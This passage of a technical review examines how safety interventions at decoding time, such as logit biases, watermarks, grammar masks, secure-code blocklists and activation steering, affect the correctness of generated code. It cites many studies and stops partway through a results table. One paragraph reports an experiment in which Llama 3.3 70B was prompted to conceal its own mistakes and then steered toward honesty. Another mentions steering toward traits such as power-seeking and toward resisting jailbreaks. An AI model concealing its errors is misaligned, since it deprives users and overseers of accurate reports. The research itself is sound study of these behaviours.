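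For code, the damage would start well before $\alpha = 1$. In the earlier example of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.999 and no acceptable substitutes, $\alpha = 0.5$ lowers each probability to 0.969 if there is only one alternative token. The chance of sampling all 200 correctly then falls from 82% to 0.2%. Greedy decoding would still produce the same program at any $\alpha$ below 1, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change their order.

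Adding $\alpha(z_i - u_i)$ to the original logit instead would avoid most of this, because it changes nothing where the two models agree. So the pilot is good evidence against the subtraction it tested, but weaker evidence against always-on methods in general. In Hu and colleagues' own results, ARGS had a milder effect. It uses a safety classifier's score to guide sampling at every token, and it kept a quality score of 53.1 at full strength.

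CARE intervenes only when a guard model flags the text. It holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user, deletes them if the guard model flags them, and generates replacements with the intervention switched on. With this setup, full-strength contrastive decoding kept a quality score of 49.6 and cut harmful responses further, to 4.57%.

Hu and colleagues got slightly better results by dropping the logit change and having the model criticise itself instead. The criticism begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized" and replaces the deleted tokens. If the guard wrongly flagged a half-written script, the apology could land in the middle of a function, and Python couldn't parse the result. The experiments wouldn't reveal this problem because they use BeaverTails, a dataset of safety questions.

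### Watermarks: an always-on bias with unit tests

Watermarking makes text easier to identify as a model's work, but it doesn't make the model's answers less harmful. It is still the closest well-studied analogue to safety interventions that bias logits, because the standard method adds a bias to logits at every token and researchers have tested it on code with unit tests.

The method is the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. At each step, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary pseudo-randomly. A fraction $\gamma$ of the tokens are "green" and the rest are "red". It adds a bias $\delta$ to every green token's logit. Someone with the key can later recreate the splits and count the green tokens, $G$, in a text of $N$ tokens:

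$$z = \frac{G - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 100 tokens should contain about 25 green ones. A count of 50 is 5.8 standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely by chance.

The split ignores what tokens mean. With $\gamma = 0.25$, there is about a 19% chance that `>=` is green after `if a` while `>` is red. A bias of 3 then raises the probability of `>=` from 27% to about 88%, and the program is probably wrong. It is equally likely that `>` is green and `>=` is red, in which case the bias helps. In the remaining 62% of cases, the two operators have the same colour and their relative odds don't change. A watermark therefore favours tokens at random, whereas a safety method favours particular ones. It shows how a bias of known size affects a program when it is applied throughout, regardless of what the program needs.

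Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, found that applying a green-list bias to every token does a lot of damage to code. In one example, the model was about to write `sum`, as in the reference solution, but `sum` was on the red list and `mean` was on the green list, so it wrote `mean` and the program failed. Their alternative, SWEET, applies the bias only when the entropy of the next-token distribution is above a threshold, and its detector ignores the low-entropy tokens.

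The table gives pass@1 for the code model StarCoder, with the detector's AUROC in brackets:

| Benchmark | No watermark | Green list at every token | SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python) | 33.4% | 25.3% (0.904) | 32.6% (0.943) |
| MBPP (Python) | 37.8% | 24.2% (0.930) | 33.2% (0.906) |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 26.3% | 8.6% (0.944) | 18.8% (0.924) |
| HumanEval in Java | 31.5% | 9.5% (0.947) | 22.6% (0.969) |

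On HumanEval, the threshold recovered almost all of the lost accuracy and improved detection. Each watermarked figure is the best pass@1 among settings with an AUROC of at least 0.9, so the bias may be stronger in one column than in the other. In a cleaner comparison, Lee and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ at 0.25 and $\delta$ at 3 and varied only the threshold. As the threshold rose, pass@1 climbed toward its unwatermarked level.

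These models are old and weak by current standards, and their scores depend strongly on the sampling settings. Lee and colleagues used a low temperature for the main results. When they raised it to 1 and sampled from the full vocabulary, StarCoder's HumanEval score fell to 18.3% without a watermark, a larger drop than the watermark caused.

### Which tokens the threshold protects

At the low temperature of SWEET's tests, a bias of 3 could rarely overturn a near-certain token, so it probably changed few closing brackets. The results therefore don't show that the tokens a bias breaks are the ones the model is most confident about.

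The threshold also protects tokens that the model is less certain about. Lee and colleagues plotted their main results for a threshold of 1.2, while an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. So SWEET doesn't bias a choice between `<` and `<=`, however uncertain the model is. Such tokens have no substitute but do have a close competitor, and they probably account for much of the accuracy that SWEET recovers. This is an inference, because Lee and colleagues didn't separate them from the near-certain tokens.

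The tokens above the threshold can often be changed without breaking the code. A large proportion of them were variable names, and the choice of name doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests. When Lee and colleagues renamed all the variables in watermarked programs, SWEET's AUROC dropped to about 0.8, because much of the watermark had been in the names.

Later work has found other ways to reduce the loss in code performance. Gu and colleagues replaced the entropy calculation with a small classifier that predicts whether the next token will be uncertain, so the detector doesn't have to run the original model. With this method, StarCoder scored 29.4% on HumanEval and 30.1% on MBPP, with detection AUROCs of 0.941 and 0.892. They also report results for EWD, which biases every token but gives the uncertain ones more weight during detection. With EWD, StarCoder scored 29.5% and 29.3%,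 well above the plain green list. A better detector can presumably work with a weaker bias, so some of the original loss came from the stronger bias that a cruder detector needed. Gu and colleagues' figures for the plain green list are identical to Lee and colleagues', so they don't look like an independent replication.

### Uncertain tokens that still matter

StarCoder lost 29% of its correct answers on DS-1000 and 12% on MBPP with SWEET, even with the threshold, so some of the tokens above the threshold must have affected whether the code was correct.

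Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, found the same weakness in prose. They gave models passages from Wikipedia and asked 1,000 questions about facts in them, such as names, dates and quantities. The models answered each question with and without a watermark. The researchers adjusted the strength of every watermark so that a detector would catch the same share of watermarked texts. At a 90% detection rate, the plain green list lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 12.9 points and SWEET lowered it by 15.0. SWEET reduced accuracy slightly more than the plain green list in all nine comparisons, across three models and three detection rates.

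They attribute this to the many factual tokens whose entropy is above SWEET's threshold. The threshold was 0.695 in this experiment, almost exactly the maximum entropy of a choice between two tokens. The entropy of a date or dosage can easily be higher because many values are plausible, even though only one is correct. SWEET also watermarks fewer tokens, so it may need a larger bias on each one to reach the same detection rate.

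Code and proofs also contain tokens that can have several plausible candidates but only one correct answer, such as a numerical constant, the name of a library method or the ending of a Lean lemma after `Nat.add_`. DS-1000 depends heavily on library calls, which might be why SWEET did so much worse there than on HumanEval. An entropy threshold protects these tokens only when the model puts most of its probability on one candidate. The same limitation applies to safety methods that use entropy to decide where to intervene.

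Ye and colleagues then tried to protect the facts by extracting the names, dates and numbers from the passage and leaving the logits of those tokens unbiased. This comes close to suspending an intervention only at low-slack tokens. The accuracy lost to the green list fell from 12.9 points to 2.4 at the same detection rate, so biasing those tokens had caused most of the errors.

The remaining errors became more common later in the answer, and after about 70 tokens they outnumbered the ones that protection had removed. Ye and colleagues traced them to the text the watermark had already changed. Even when they watermarked only the ordinary words, the models' attention to the relevant part of the passage was weaker by the time they reached a fact. A logit bias can therefore cause an error at a token where it isn't applied. Many programs are longer than 70 tokens, but it is an open question whether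 changes to their early tokens have a similar effect, since a changed variable name may matter less than a changed sentence.

### When the push exceeds the margin

A bias that is harmless for one token may be nowhere near enough to change another. Deng, Seif and Xie (2026), in *Watermarkability*, worked out how large it has to be. If the unmodified model gives the favoured tokens a total probability of $M$, the bias that raises this to a target $\tau$ is

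$$\delta = \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - \ln\frac{M}{1-M}$$

Raising a probability from 50% to 99% takes a logit bias of 4.6, and raising it from 1% to 99% takes twice that, 9.2. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, is 0.64 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so doubling the bias produces about seven times the distortion.

They compared this predicted effect with the measured effect of six watermark rules on two models, using a bias of 20, strong enough to make almost every token a favoured one. The correlation between the predicted effect and the rise in log-perplexity was 0.93. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, so a rise means the watermark has forced less natural choices.

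Perplexity rose more for the stronger model under every rule. It reached between 3.6 and 13.2 times its normal value for Qwen3-8B, but at most 3.7 times for the much smaller OPT-125M. A more capable model tends to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens, so a random set of favoured tokens more often leaves out the one it would have chosen. If that pattern holds for code, results from old models such as StarCoder may understate the effect of a strong bias on a current one.

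However, low perplexity doesn't mean that text is correct. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the watermarked answer had a lower perplexity than the original even though it changed the case name "Doe v. Smith" to "Doe v. Smithson". A bias that swaps `>` for `>=` would barely change the perplexity, because both are natural to write.

Whether the third premise holds depends largely on what the developer holds fixed. With greedy decoding and a fixed bias of 2 or 3, the bias can change only contested tokens, where the top token's lead over its rivals is small. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that StarCoder's programs contained enough of these tokens for it to lose a quarter of its correct answers on HumanEval. But a developer may keep raising the bias until the model meets a target, such as a detection rate or a maximum share of harmful answers. The bias can then change even near-certain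 tokens, such as a closing bracket, and the distortion is greatest at those tokens.

Which tokens a bias favors matters as much as how large the bias is. A bias toward "Sorry" won't change an operator in the middle of an expression, because the logit for "Sorry" is too low there for the bias to make it the top choice. SafeDecoding won't either, because it has stopped adjusting the output by then. Contrastive decoding could most plausibly swap one operator for another, because it adjusts each operator according to how much the safe and unsafe models disagree about it. The models have no obvious reason to disagree about `>` and `>=`, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

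## Forbidding tokens: grammars, schemas and secure-code rules

Unlike a small logit bias, a ban works at any margin, because it sets a token's probability to zero however high it was. The third premise of the low-slack hypothesis, that the push exceeds the margin, therefore holds wherever a ban removes the model's first choice. Whether the ban does harm depends on whether that choice was correct. Format rules mostly forbid tokens that would have broken the output anyway, but a list of dangerous functions can forbid the only token that works.

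### How the software computes the mask

Software can work out the permitted tokens in different ways. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes an incremental parser that takes the grammar and the text so far and returns the set of permitted tokens. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) get the same result by trial and error. They sample a token and check whether any valid program begins with the text so far plus that token. If none does, they set the token's probability to zero, rescale the others and sample again. This usually takes only a few tries and no extra runs of the model.

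An ordinary compiler can't do this check. It would reject `return [a for a in ages if a` as incomplete, although many valid programs contain that text.

### A proof that masking does no harm

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that under certain conditions a mask cannot lower the chance of a correct answer. Without the mask, the chance of writing the correct answer $y^*$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Rescaling divides each of those probabilities by $Z$, the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens at that step:

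$$P_{\text{mask}}(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

No $Z$ is greater than 1, so the chance can't fall. It rises if the model gives any probability to a forbidden token along the way. Suppose a model starts its reply with the required brace 80% of the time and fills in the right number 90% of those times. The chance of a correct object is 72% without the mask and 90% with it.

The proof covers sampling, but greedy decoding is just as safe. If the model's greedy answer is correct and the rule permits it, the mask doesn't change the output, because each token in the answer was already the most probable and remains so after the mask removes other tokens.

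Nguyen and colleagues assume a single correct answer, but `stale` has many correct versions with different variable names. Their argument applies to each version separately, so the total chance of a correct program can't fall if the rule permits all of them. If the rule excludes some, the total falls unless the gain on the others makes up for the loss.

A rule can exclude correct answers for trivial reasons. Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code fence, which many scripts strip before parsing, but a mask built from the JSON schema forbids the fence. If the developer would have accepted the fenced answer, the mask has removed a correct output and the proof no longer applies. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem by counting fenced answers as wrong, and they warn that a schema must permit every format the developer considers correct.

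The proof also assumes that the model's reasoning is fixed and that the mask applies only to the answer. When the mask covers the reasoning too, it may cut off the lines of thought that lead to the right answer. A schema with a single `answer` field is the extreme case, because the model can't work anything out before it answers. If the mask cuts off both good and bad reasoning, accuracy can rise or fall. Forcing models to start with "Let's think step by step" generally improved their results on school maths and on the AIME 2026 competition, but Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6 points on the competition problems.

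### The mask looks only one token ahead

Even when the conditions hold, the proof only compares the masked model with the same model unmasked. Another method of enforcing the same rule might do much better.

Suppose a model writes database queries under a rule that permits only part of the SQL language, and a query can open in two ways, A and B. Without the mask, the model starts with A 90% of the time, but only 1% of those queries obey the rule. It starts with B the other 10% of the time, and all of those queries obey it. Some permitted queries begin with each opening, so the mask blocks neither, and the model still picks B 10% of the time. When it picks A, the mask forces it to write one of the few permitted queries that start that way.

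If we instead remove the mask, let the model write freely and discard every query that breaks the rule, each attempt produces a valid query through A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and through B with probability 0.1. Of the remaining queries, 0.1/0.109, or 92%, begin with B.

If only B answers the user's question, the masked model is right 10% of the time. As the proof guarantees, that is no worse than without the mask, but resampling would be right 92% of the time. The mask also makes errors harder to notice, because 90% of the outputs are now valid but wrong, whereas 89% previously broke the rule and could be caught by the software.

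Resampling would take about nine attempts per query here, and far more under a stricter rule. Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to reach the same 92% with less computation. The ideal method multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the chance that the model will then complete a valid output. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.009 and B gets 0.1, which gives the same proportions as resampling. But calculating that chance requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is generally impractical, as *GrammarRL* (2026) points out.

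Researchers therefore approximate it. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, samples repeatedly and adjusts the weights based on which openings have failed. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small predictor for each grammar on 1,000 unconstrained outputs. The predictor uses the parser's current state and the candidate token to estimate the chance of a valid ending. On average, the resulting output distribution was four to five times closer to the ideal than plain masking's, measured by KL divergence. The method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

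KL divergence doesn't measure correctness, though. If A were the right opening in the example, plain masking would choose it 90% of the time and a perfectly aligned method only 8%. Alignment with the grammar helps when the outputs the model can finish validly are also the ones that solve the task.

### Does the format or the mask cost accuracy?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter formats did more damage. Dottxt, the company that develops the constrained-decoding library Outlines, replied the same year that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained conditions differed in more than the constraint. If a prompt asks for JSON in one condition and free text in the other, a difference in results could come from the request, the token mask or both.

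*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. It tested six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition maths problems, graduate science questions and logic puzzles. Asking for a format in the prompt, with no mask, lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points. Adding the mask under the same prompt lowered it by another 1.6 points and raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%. Most of the accuracy loss was therefore present before the mask was added.

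Asking for a format seems to do harm by shortening the model's visible reasoning. Of about 110,000 paired answers, 71% were shorter in the structured format, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the length had changed most. When the model first answered freely and then reformatted its answer, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two. Three of the four small commercial models in the study lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format but no mask enforced it. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites another analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

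Nguyen and colleagues also kept the prompt and the expected format the same. They used eleven open models, ten to solve the tasks and one only to reformat answers. In these comparisons, the masked version did as well as the unmasked one or better. The largest improvements are weak evidence of better reasoning. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on school maths in JSON, but only 0.2% of its unmasked answers had parsed.

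In one task, the model joins the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% when it reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. The score stayed at 53.6% when a mask enforced only the JSON format, and rose to 71.0% when the mask also required exactly four letters. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". The four-letter rule prevented it from stopping after three letters, and it wrote "oyaa".

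The same model, Llama 3 8B, scored only 2% on the task when it had to put its reasoning in a JSON field, even with both rules in force. The mask did no harm here, since the model scored zero with the same prompt and no mask.

The mask lowered scores by 1.6 points in one study and did not lower them in the other, but the studies score malformed answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count any answer outside the required format as wrong, so a mask that permits every well-formed answer removes only answers that would have earned no credit. Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer from malformed output, so a mask can remove responses that would have earned credit. Lee and colleagues' models also reasoned inside the format, a case the proof does not cover.

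A grammar can make some reasoning impossible to write. The XML grammar that Lee and colleagues used for maths forbids the characters `<` and `>` inside the reasoning and the answer, presumably to keep them from being mistaken for tags. A model therefore can't write "since x > 0". If a developer used that grammar to deliver `stale`, the model could write the operator, right or wrong, only as an escape code.

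GPT-5.4 nano, a commercial model, did far worse under this grammar. It lost 59 points on maths with the XML mask, but fewer than 3 when the prompt requested the same format. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The ban on angle brackets is probably not the main reason, because the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar, and GPT-5.4 nano also did badly with a LaTeX grammar. It lost nothing with a JSON mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it for structured output in JSON and that the training didn't carry over to other formats.

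### Valid schema, wrong answer

Very small models have more trouble with schemas. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on short arithmetic, logic and tracking problems. Enforcing a schema with a single answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share with the right answer from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share that was valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

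Much of that loss disappears if malformed answers count as failures. The share of outputs that were both usable by software and correct fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under the schema because it was so bad at producing JSON without the schema.

Ray's calendar experiment is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into JSON tool calls. With only an instruction to write JSON, every call was valid and 91.5% were correct. When Ray enforced the schema, every call was still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. All 104 incorrect calls had the wrong duration. In one, the user asked for 30 minutes and the model wrote 180, a value a calendar program would accept.

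The proof suggests that the schema alone can't have caused this. If none of the 200 unmasked calls broke the schema, a mask that blocks only schema violations would have had almost nothing to block. Something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt or the grammar that the decoding engine enforced. Engines sometimes fix the field order or spacing, which the schema leaves open, and this can force a model away from the text it would otherwise write. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy differed between two engines running the same schema, so such details can matter. The result is a good reason to test a constrained system's answers, but it isn't clear evidence that masking caused the errors.

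A mask can also affect an answer indirectly, by restricting the text the model reads before it tries again. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tested Qwen3-8B on 100 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. After a wrong answer, the model wrote a reflection on its mistake and tried again. The reflection was free text in one version, while in the other a mask required JSON with one of five error types and a rule for correcting the mistake.

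Accuracy fell from 50% with free reflection to 38% with the mask. The masked version missed 23 questions that the free version got right, and correctly answered 11 that the free version got wrong. The drop narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.059).

In 96 of the 100 first reflections, the model identified the formatting of its answer as the problem, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. The diagnosis was sometimes correct. For example, the grader rejected "Three" where the expected answer was "three centuries".

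Zhou describes the drop as an alignment tax of constrained decoding, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. The constrained version also had different instructions, which included the five error types. Zhou also chose the questions based on an earlier run of free reflection, taking 55 that it had eventually solved and 45 that it had not. Some of those successes were probably luck, which would make any other method look worse by comparison.

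### Type rules improve code

Lee and colleagues caution against extending their results to code, because a constraint on a program can encode part of what makes it correct. Type-constrained decoding is an example. Mündler and colleagues applied it to TypeScript, a version of JavaScript whose compiler checks that a program uses each value according to its type.

In one of their examples, CodeLlama 34B had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` held a number. It would have continued with `, 10)`, which is valid syntax but a type error, because `parseInt` expects text. A mask built from the grammar would permit this. The type-based mask searched for ways to get text from a number, found `.toString()`, and rejected the model's choice. The model then wrote `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

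Across models of 2 to 34 billion parameters, the type rules cut compilation errors by more than half when the models wrote new functions or translated existing ones. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, for example from 60% to about 63%. The relative gain averaged 37% when the models repaired code that didn't compile. Only 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors, so masks based on grammar alone have little effect on ordinary code.

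The gain in correctness is much smaller than the drop in errors, because type rules can't prevent mistakes such as writing `>=` instead of `>`, where both operators have the right type.

Type rules act on low-slack tokens, as the hypothesis requires, but they improve the result. They remove tokens after which the program could not have compiled and shift the probability to tokens that might still work. They could harm a correct program only if it used a feature outside the part of TypeScript that Mündler and colleagues' software covers.

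### When the banned token is the right one

A complete grammar of Python permits every correct Python program, but a blocklist can exclude correct programs because it bans words or functions that are often harmful but that some correct programs need.

In the maintenance script from the first example, once `stale` has found the old processes, the next step would naturally be `process.kill()`. A safety rule might forbid `kill` because malicious scripts use it to shut down antivirus software. The model could write `process.terminate()` instead, but on Linux this sends a request that a frozen process may ignore. The program would then fail a test that checks whether the process is gone.

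How much a ban lowers the pass rate depends on how well the alternatives to the banned token work. Suppose that after `process.` the model gives `kill` a probability of 90% and `terminate` 10%, and that programs using `kill` pass the tests 95% of the time, while those using `terminate` pass 30% of the time. Banning `kill` makes every program use `terminate`, which lowers the average pass rate from 88.5% to 30%. If programs using either method passed equally often, the ban would not change the pass rate.

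Such a ban may not even prevent the dangerous action. If the rule names only `process.kill`, the model can write `os.kill(pid, 9)`, which does the same thing on Linux. Forbidding the word "kill" everywhere blocks both calls, but it also blocks harmless uses, such as a comment or a variable called `killed_count`.

A ban can cause errors even when acceptable substitutes exist. Nguyen and colleagues asked four small models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but applied a mask that blocked both words and allowed only ten alternatives, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. When the mask allowed only the two original labels, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

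Rescaling is a likely explanation. Suppose a model gives "Positive" 95%, "Bad" 0.2% and "Good" 0.1%. If "Positive" is banned, "Bad" becomes the top choice of the two and is twice as likely as "Good", even though the model had put 95% on the review being positive. The order of such unlikely tokens hardly mattered before the ban, so training would have done little to correct it. Nguyen and colleagues find the result encouraging for content filters because most answers were still correct, but an error rate several points higher would be a serious problem for code.

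### Constrained decoding for secure code

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how safety rules affect whether programs work. Its benchmark has 91 tasks in Python, C and C++ in which a model could easily introduce a security flaw. Unit tests check whether each program works, and two static analysers look for flaws.

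For each task, Fu and colleagues listed phrases that the program must or must not contain. A program that reads a YAML file, for example, must use `yaml.safe_load` and must not use `yaml.load`. The software extends 25 partial programs at once. It avoids tokens that would lead to a forbidden phrase and forces some of the partial programs to start a required one. It then keeps the most probable candidates at each stage of progress toward the required phrases.

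The table compares this method with the same kind of search without constraints:

| Model | Passes the tests: without / with constraints | Passes the tests and the security check: without / with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2.7B | 61.4% / 61.1% | 33.8% / 51.3% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 77.6% / 70.8% | 46.1% / 59.6% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 78.4% / 76.2% | 50.5% / 59.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.2% / 72.2% | 49.9% / 58.5% |
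| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 80.7% / 71.9% | 46.6% / 58.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 81.7% / 69.8% | 49.0% / 60.9% |

The constraints lowered pass@1 for all six models, by up to 11.8 points, but every model also produced more programs that were both working and secure. With CodeLlama, the share of programs that worked but had a security flaw fell from 33% to 9%. About half of that drop was matched by a rise in secure working programs, and the rest by a rise in programs that didn't work.

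How much the constraints lower a model's score depends on the baseline. Compared with ordinary sampling, they lowered CodeLlama's score by only 5.6 points, from 75.5%, while the constrained search raised CodeGen's by 11 points, from 49.9%.

Some of the rules could easily exclude correct and secure programs. In two tasks that serve files from a folder, the rules forbid `os.path.join`, although a program can safely join a path and then check that the result is still inside the folder. In a C task about freed memory, the word `buffer` is on the blocklist, which could also rule out safe programs. In tasks that run shell commands, the rules forbid joining a variable to a string with `+`, even if the program has already checked the variable.

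Required phrases cause a similar problem. One task requires the text `if (buf == NULL)` to check that memory allocation succeeded. In C, `if (!buf)` does the same thing but doesn't satisfy the rule. The tests and the security check alone would allow some choice of token after `if (`, but the rule removes it. Fu and colleagues didn't measure how many correct programs their rules excluded, so the lost points may also come from forcing a phrase into the wrong place or from failing to satisfy the rules, which they score as zero.

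The experiment also favours this kind of rule, because someone who knew the likely flaw wrote the phrases for each task. A company that applied one list to every request would block `os.path.join` in programs where it poses no risk. The models tested are old, and stronger ones may need less help avoiding these flaws.

A later paper, *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), combined the constraints with activation steering to reduce the loss. Compared with constraints alone, this raised pass@1 by 6.9 points and the share of secure working programs by 1.8 points on average, so at least some of the lost correctness can be recovered.

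*DeepGuard* (2026) trains the model to write secure code and replaces the ban with a logit bias. During training, it raises a token's score when the token appears in secure code and lowers it when the token appears in vulnerable code. At inference, it converts these scores into the bias, which is stronger when the prompt looks riskier. The model can still write `kill` if it gives that token a high enough probability. But the bias stays the same throughout the answer, so it applies equally to safe and dangerous uses of a function.

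*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) changes the model's weights instead, arguing that decoding-time methods add overhead to every request and protect only the outputs they are applied to.

Livshits (2026) defends hard constraints in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*. He argues that AI tools that search finished code for flaws will always miss some rare ones, which a stronger attacker may find later. A rule that makes a class of flaw impossible to write doesn't have this weakness.

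However, Livshits also notes a basic problem with any rule applied from left to right. If a program has read a user's input but not yet checked it, the check may still come on the next line, so the software can't yet classify the program as insecure. A mask that forbids only beginnings that no secure program could have will therefore forbid very little, while one that acts earlier will exclude some secure programs. Type rules have less of this problem, because the software can often detect a wrong type as soon as the model writes the expression.

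Livshits suggests enforcing the rules in diffusion models, which generate a whole block of code together, so that a rule can consider the entire block. Fu and colleagues tested MuCoLa, an earlier method that adjusts all of a program's tokens together, on StarCoder2. With MuCoLa, only 46.1% of programs passed the tests, compared with 70.8% with their left-to-right method. MuCoLa had trouble distinguishing `[` from `(`, and confusing the two seldom matters in prose but usually breaks a program.

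## Steering activations: the cost in mathematics and general ability

Developers who ban a token such as `kill` or add 2 to its logit know which token they are changing and by how much. They can't be sure of this with a steering vector, because its effect on each logit depends on the context. Researchers have therefore mostly measured the effect on ability by comparing a model's test scores with and without steering. The results range from no measurable loss to the loss of almost every correct answer.

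### How one vector moves every logit

Let $z_i(h)$ be the logit of token $i$ as a function of the activation $h$ at the steered layer. For a small strength $\alpha$, the effect of adding $\alpha v$ is approximately

$$z_i(h + \alpha v) \approx z_i(h) + \alpha\, \nabla_h z_i \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla_h z_i$ measures how sensitive the logit is to each entry of the activation. It depends on the text so far because the later layers aren't linear. If it were the same in every context, steering would be equivalent to adding a fixed bias to each token's logit.

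In `stale`, steering changes the margin between `>` and `>=` by $\alpha$ times the difference between the two tokens' values of $\nabla_h z_i \cdot v$. Suppose this difference is −0.3 after `if a`. At $\alpha = 4$, the margin falls from 1 to −0.2, and greedy decoding writes `>=`. In another function the difference might be +0.05, and the same vector would slightly increase the right operator's margin.

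Many methods steer every token, including those in the prompt. Attention then carries the changes forward, so the logit at position $T$ shifts by a sum over all the positions up to that point:

$$\Delta z_i \approx \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{h_t} z_i \cdot v$$

The last term is the direct effect of steering at the position where the model chooses the operator. The other terms come from earlier tokens, so switching off steering just at the operator removes only the last term.

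In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to conceal its own mistakes, then added an honesty vector at layer 26 of 80. A judge model scored the answers for honesty from 0 to 100. The average was 24 without steering, 75 with steering at every token, and 38 with steering at the generated tokens alone. Most of the gain therefore depended on changing the activations of the prompt. If steering damages code in the same way, much of the harm may occur while the model processes the prompt, before it generates any code.

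### Validity decay

The first-order formula fails when steering is strong. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, propose an explanation for what happens then. They assume that training concentrates a model's activations near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that the later layers handle an activation less reliably the further it lies from that surface. They call this loss of reliability validity decay. For positive strengths, they model the remaining validity as

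$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the surface, and $L$ and $p$ control how quickly validity falls on either side. All three parameters take separate values for negative strengths.

Xu and colleagues then distinguish preference, which is how strongly the model leans toward the steered trait, from utility, which is its ability to give a sensible answer of either kind. They express both as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

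$$\text{preference} = (a\alpha + c)\,D(\alpha) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = c_u\,D(\alpha) + b_u$$

Steering pushes preference directly, through the term $a\alpha$, but affects utility only by reducing validity.

Suppose $\alpha_0 = 0$, $L = 4$ and $p = 1$. Validity is then 0.8 at a strength of 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.2 at 4. If preference is $2\alpha D$, it is 1.6, 2.0 and 1.6 at those strengths. If utility is $6D - 2$, the chance of a sensible answer falls from 98% without steering to 94%, 73% and 31%. Raising the strength from 2 to 4 would therefore weaken the intended effect and leave fewer than a third of answers sensible.

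These curves fitted the measurements closely, with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most cases. But a formula with this many adjustable values can fit many smooth curves, so the fit is only weak evidence that distance from a manifold causes the decline in utility. The experiments steered Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 and Qwen2.5 7B at layer 14, using traits such as psychopathy and power-seeking. Utility stayed near its maximum only in a narrow range around zero steering strength.

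Their measure of utility is the total probability that the model gives to two prewritten answers, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite. This measure also has little to do with correctness. A steered model that preferred `age` to `a` as a variable name would lose utility even if every program it wrote passed the tests.

If the account is right, gentle steering should cause errors only by changing individual token choices that were already close, while strong steering should make the model worse at everything.

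### Refusal steering on maths problems

Early results for refusal steering were discouraging. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more often by amplifying a feature they had found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. The model resisted jailbreaks better, but its scores on general benchmarks fell, though the questions had nothing to do with refusal.

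In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared several newer methods on 100 competition problems from MATH and 100 school problems from GSM8K, using greedy decoding. The simplest method adds the same refusal vector to every prompt. Surgical first removes the part of the vector that causes false refusals, and Jailbreak Antidote changes only some entries of the activation. CAST adds the vector only to prompts that it classifies as harmful. AlphaSteer, the paper's own method, learns a transformation that leaves the activations of harmless prompts almost unchanged.

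Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved, first on MATH and then on GSM8K:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 45 / 81 | 67 / 96 | 44 / 79 |
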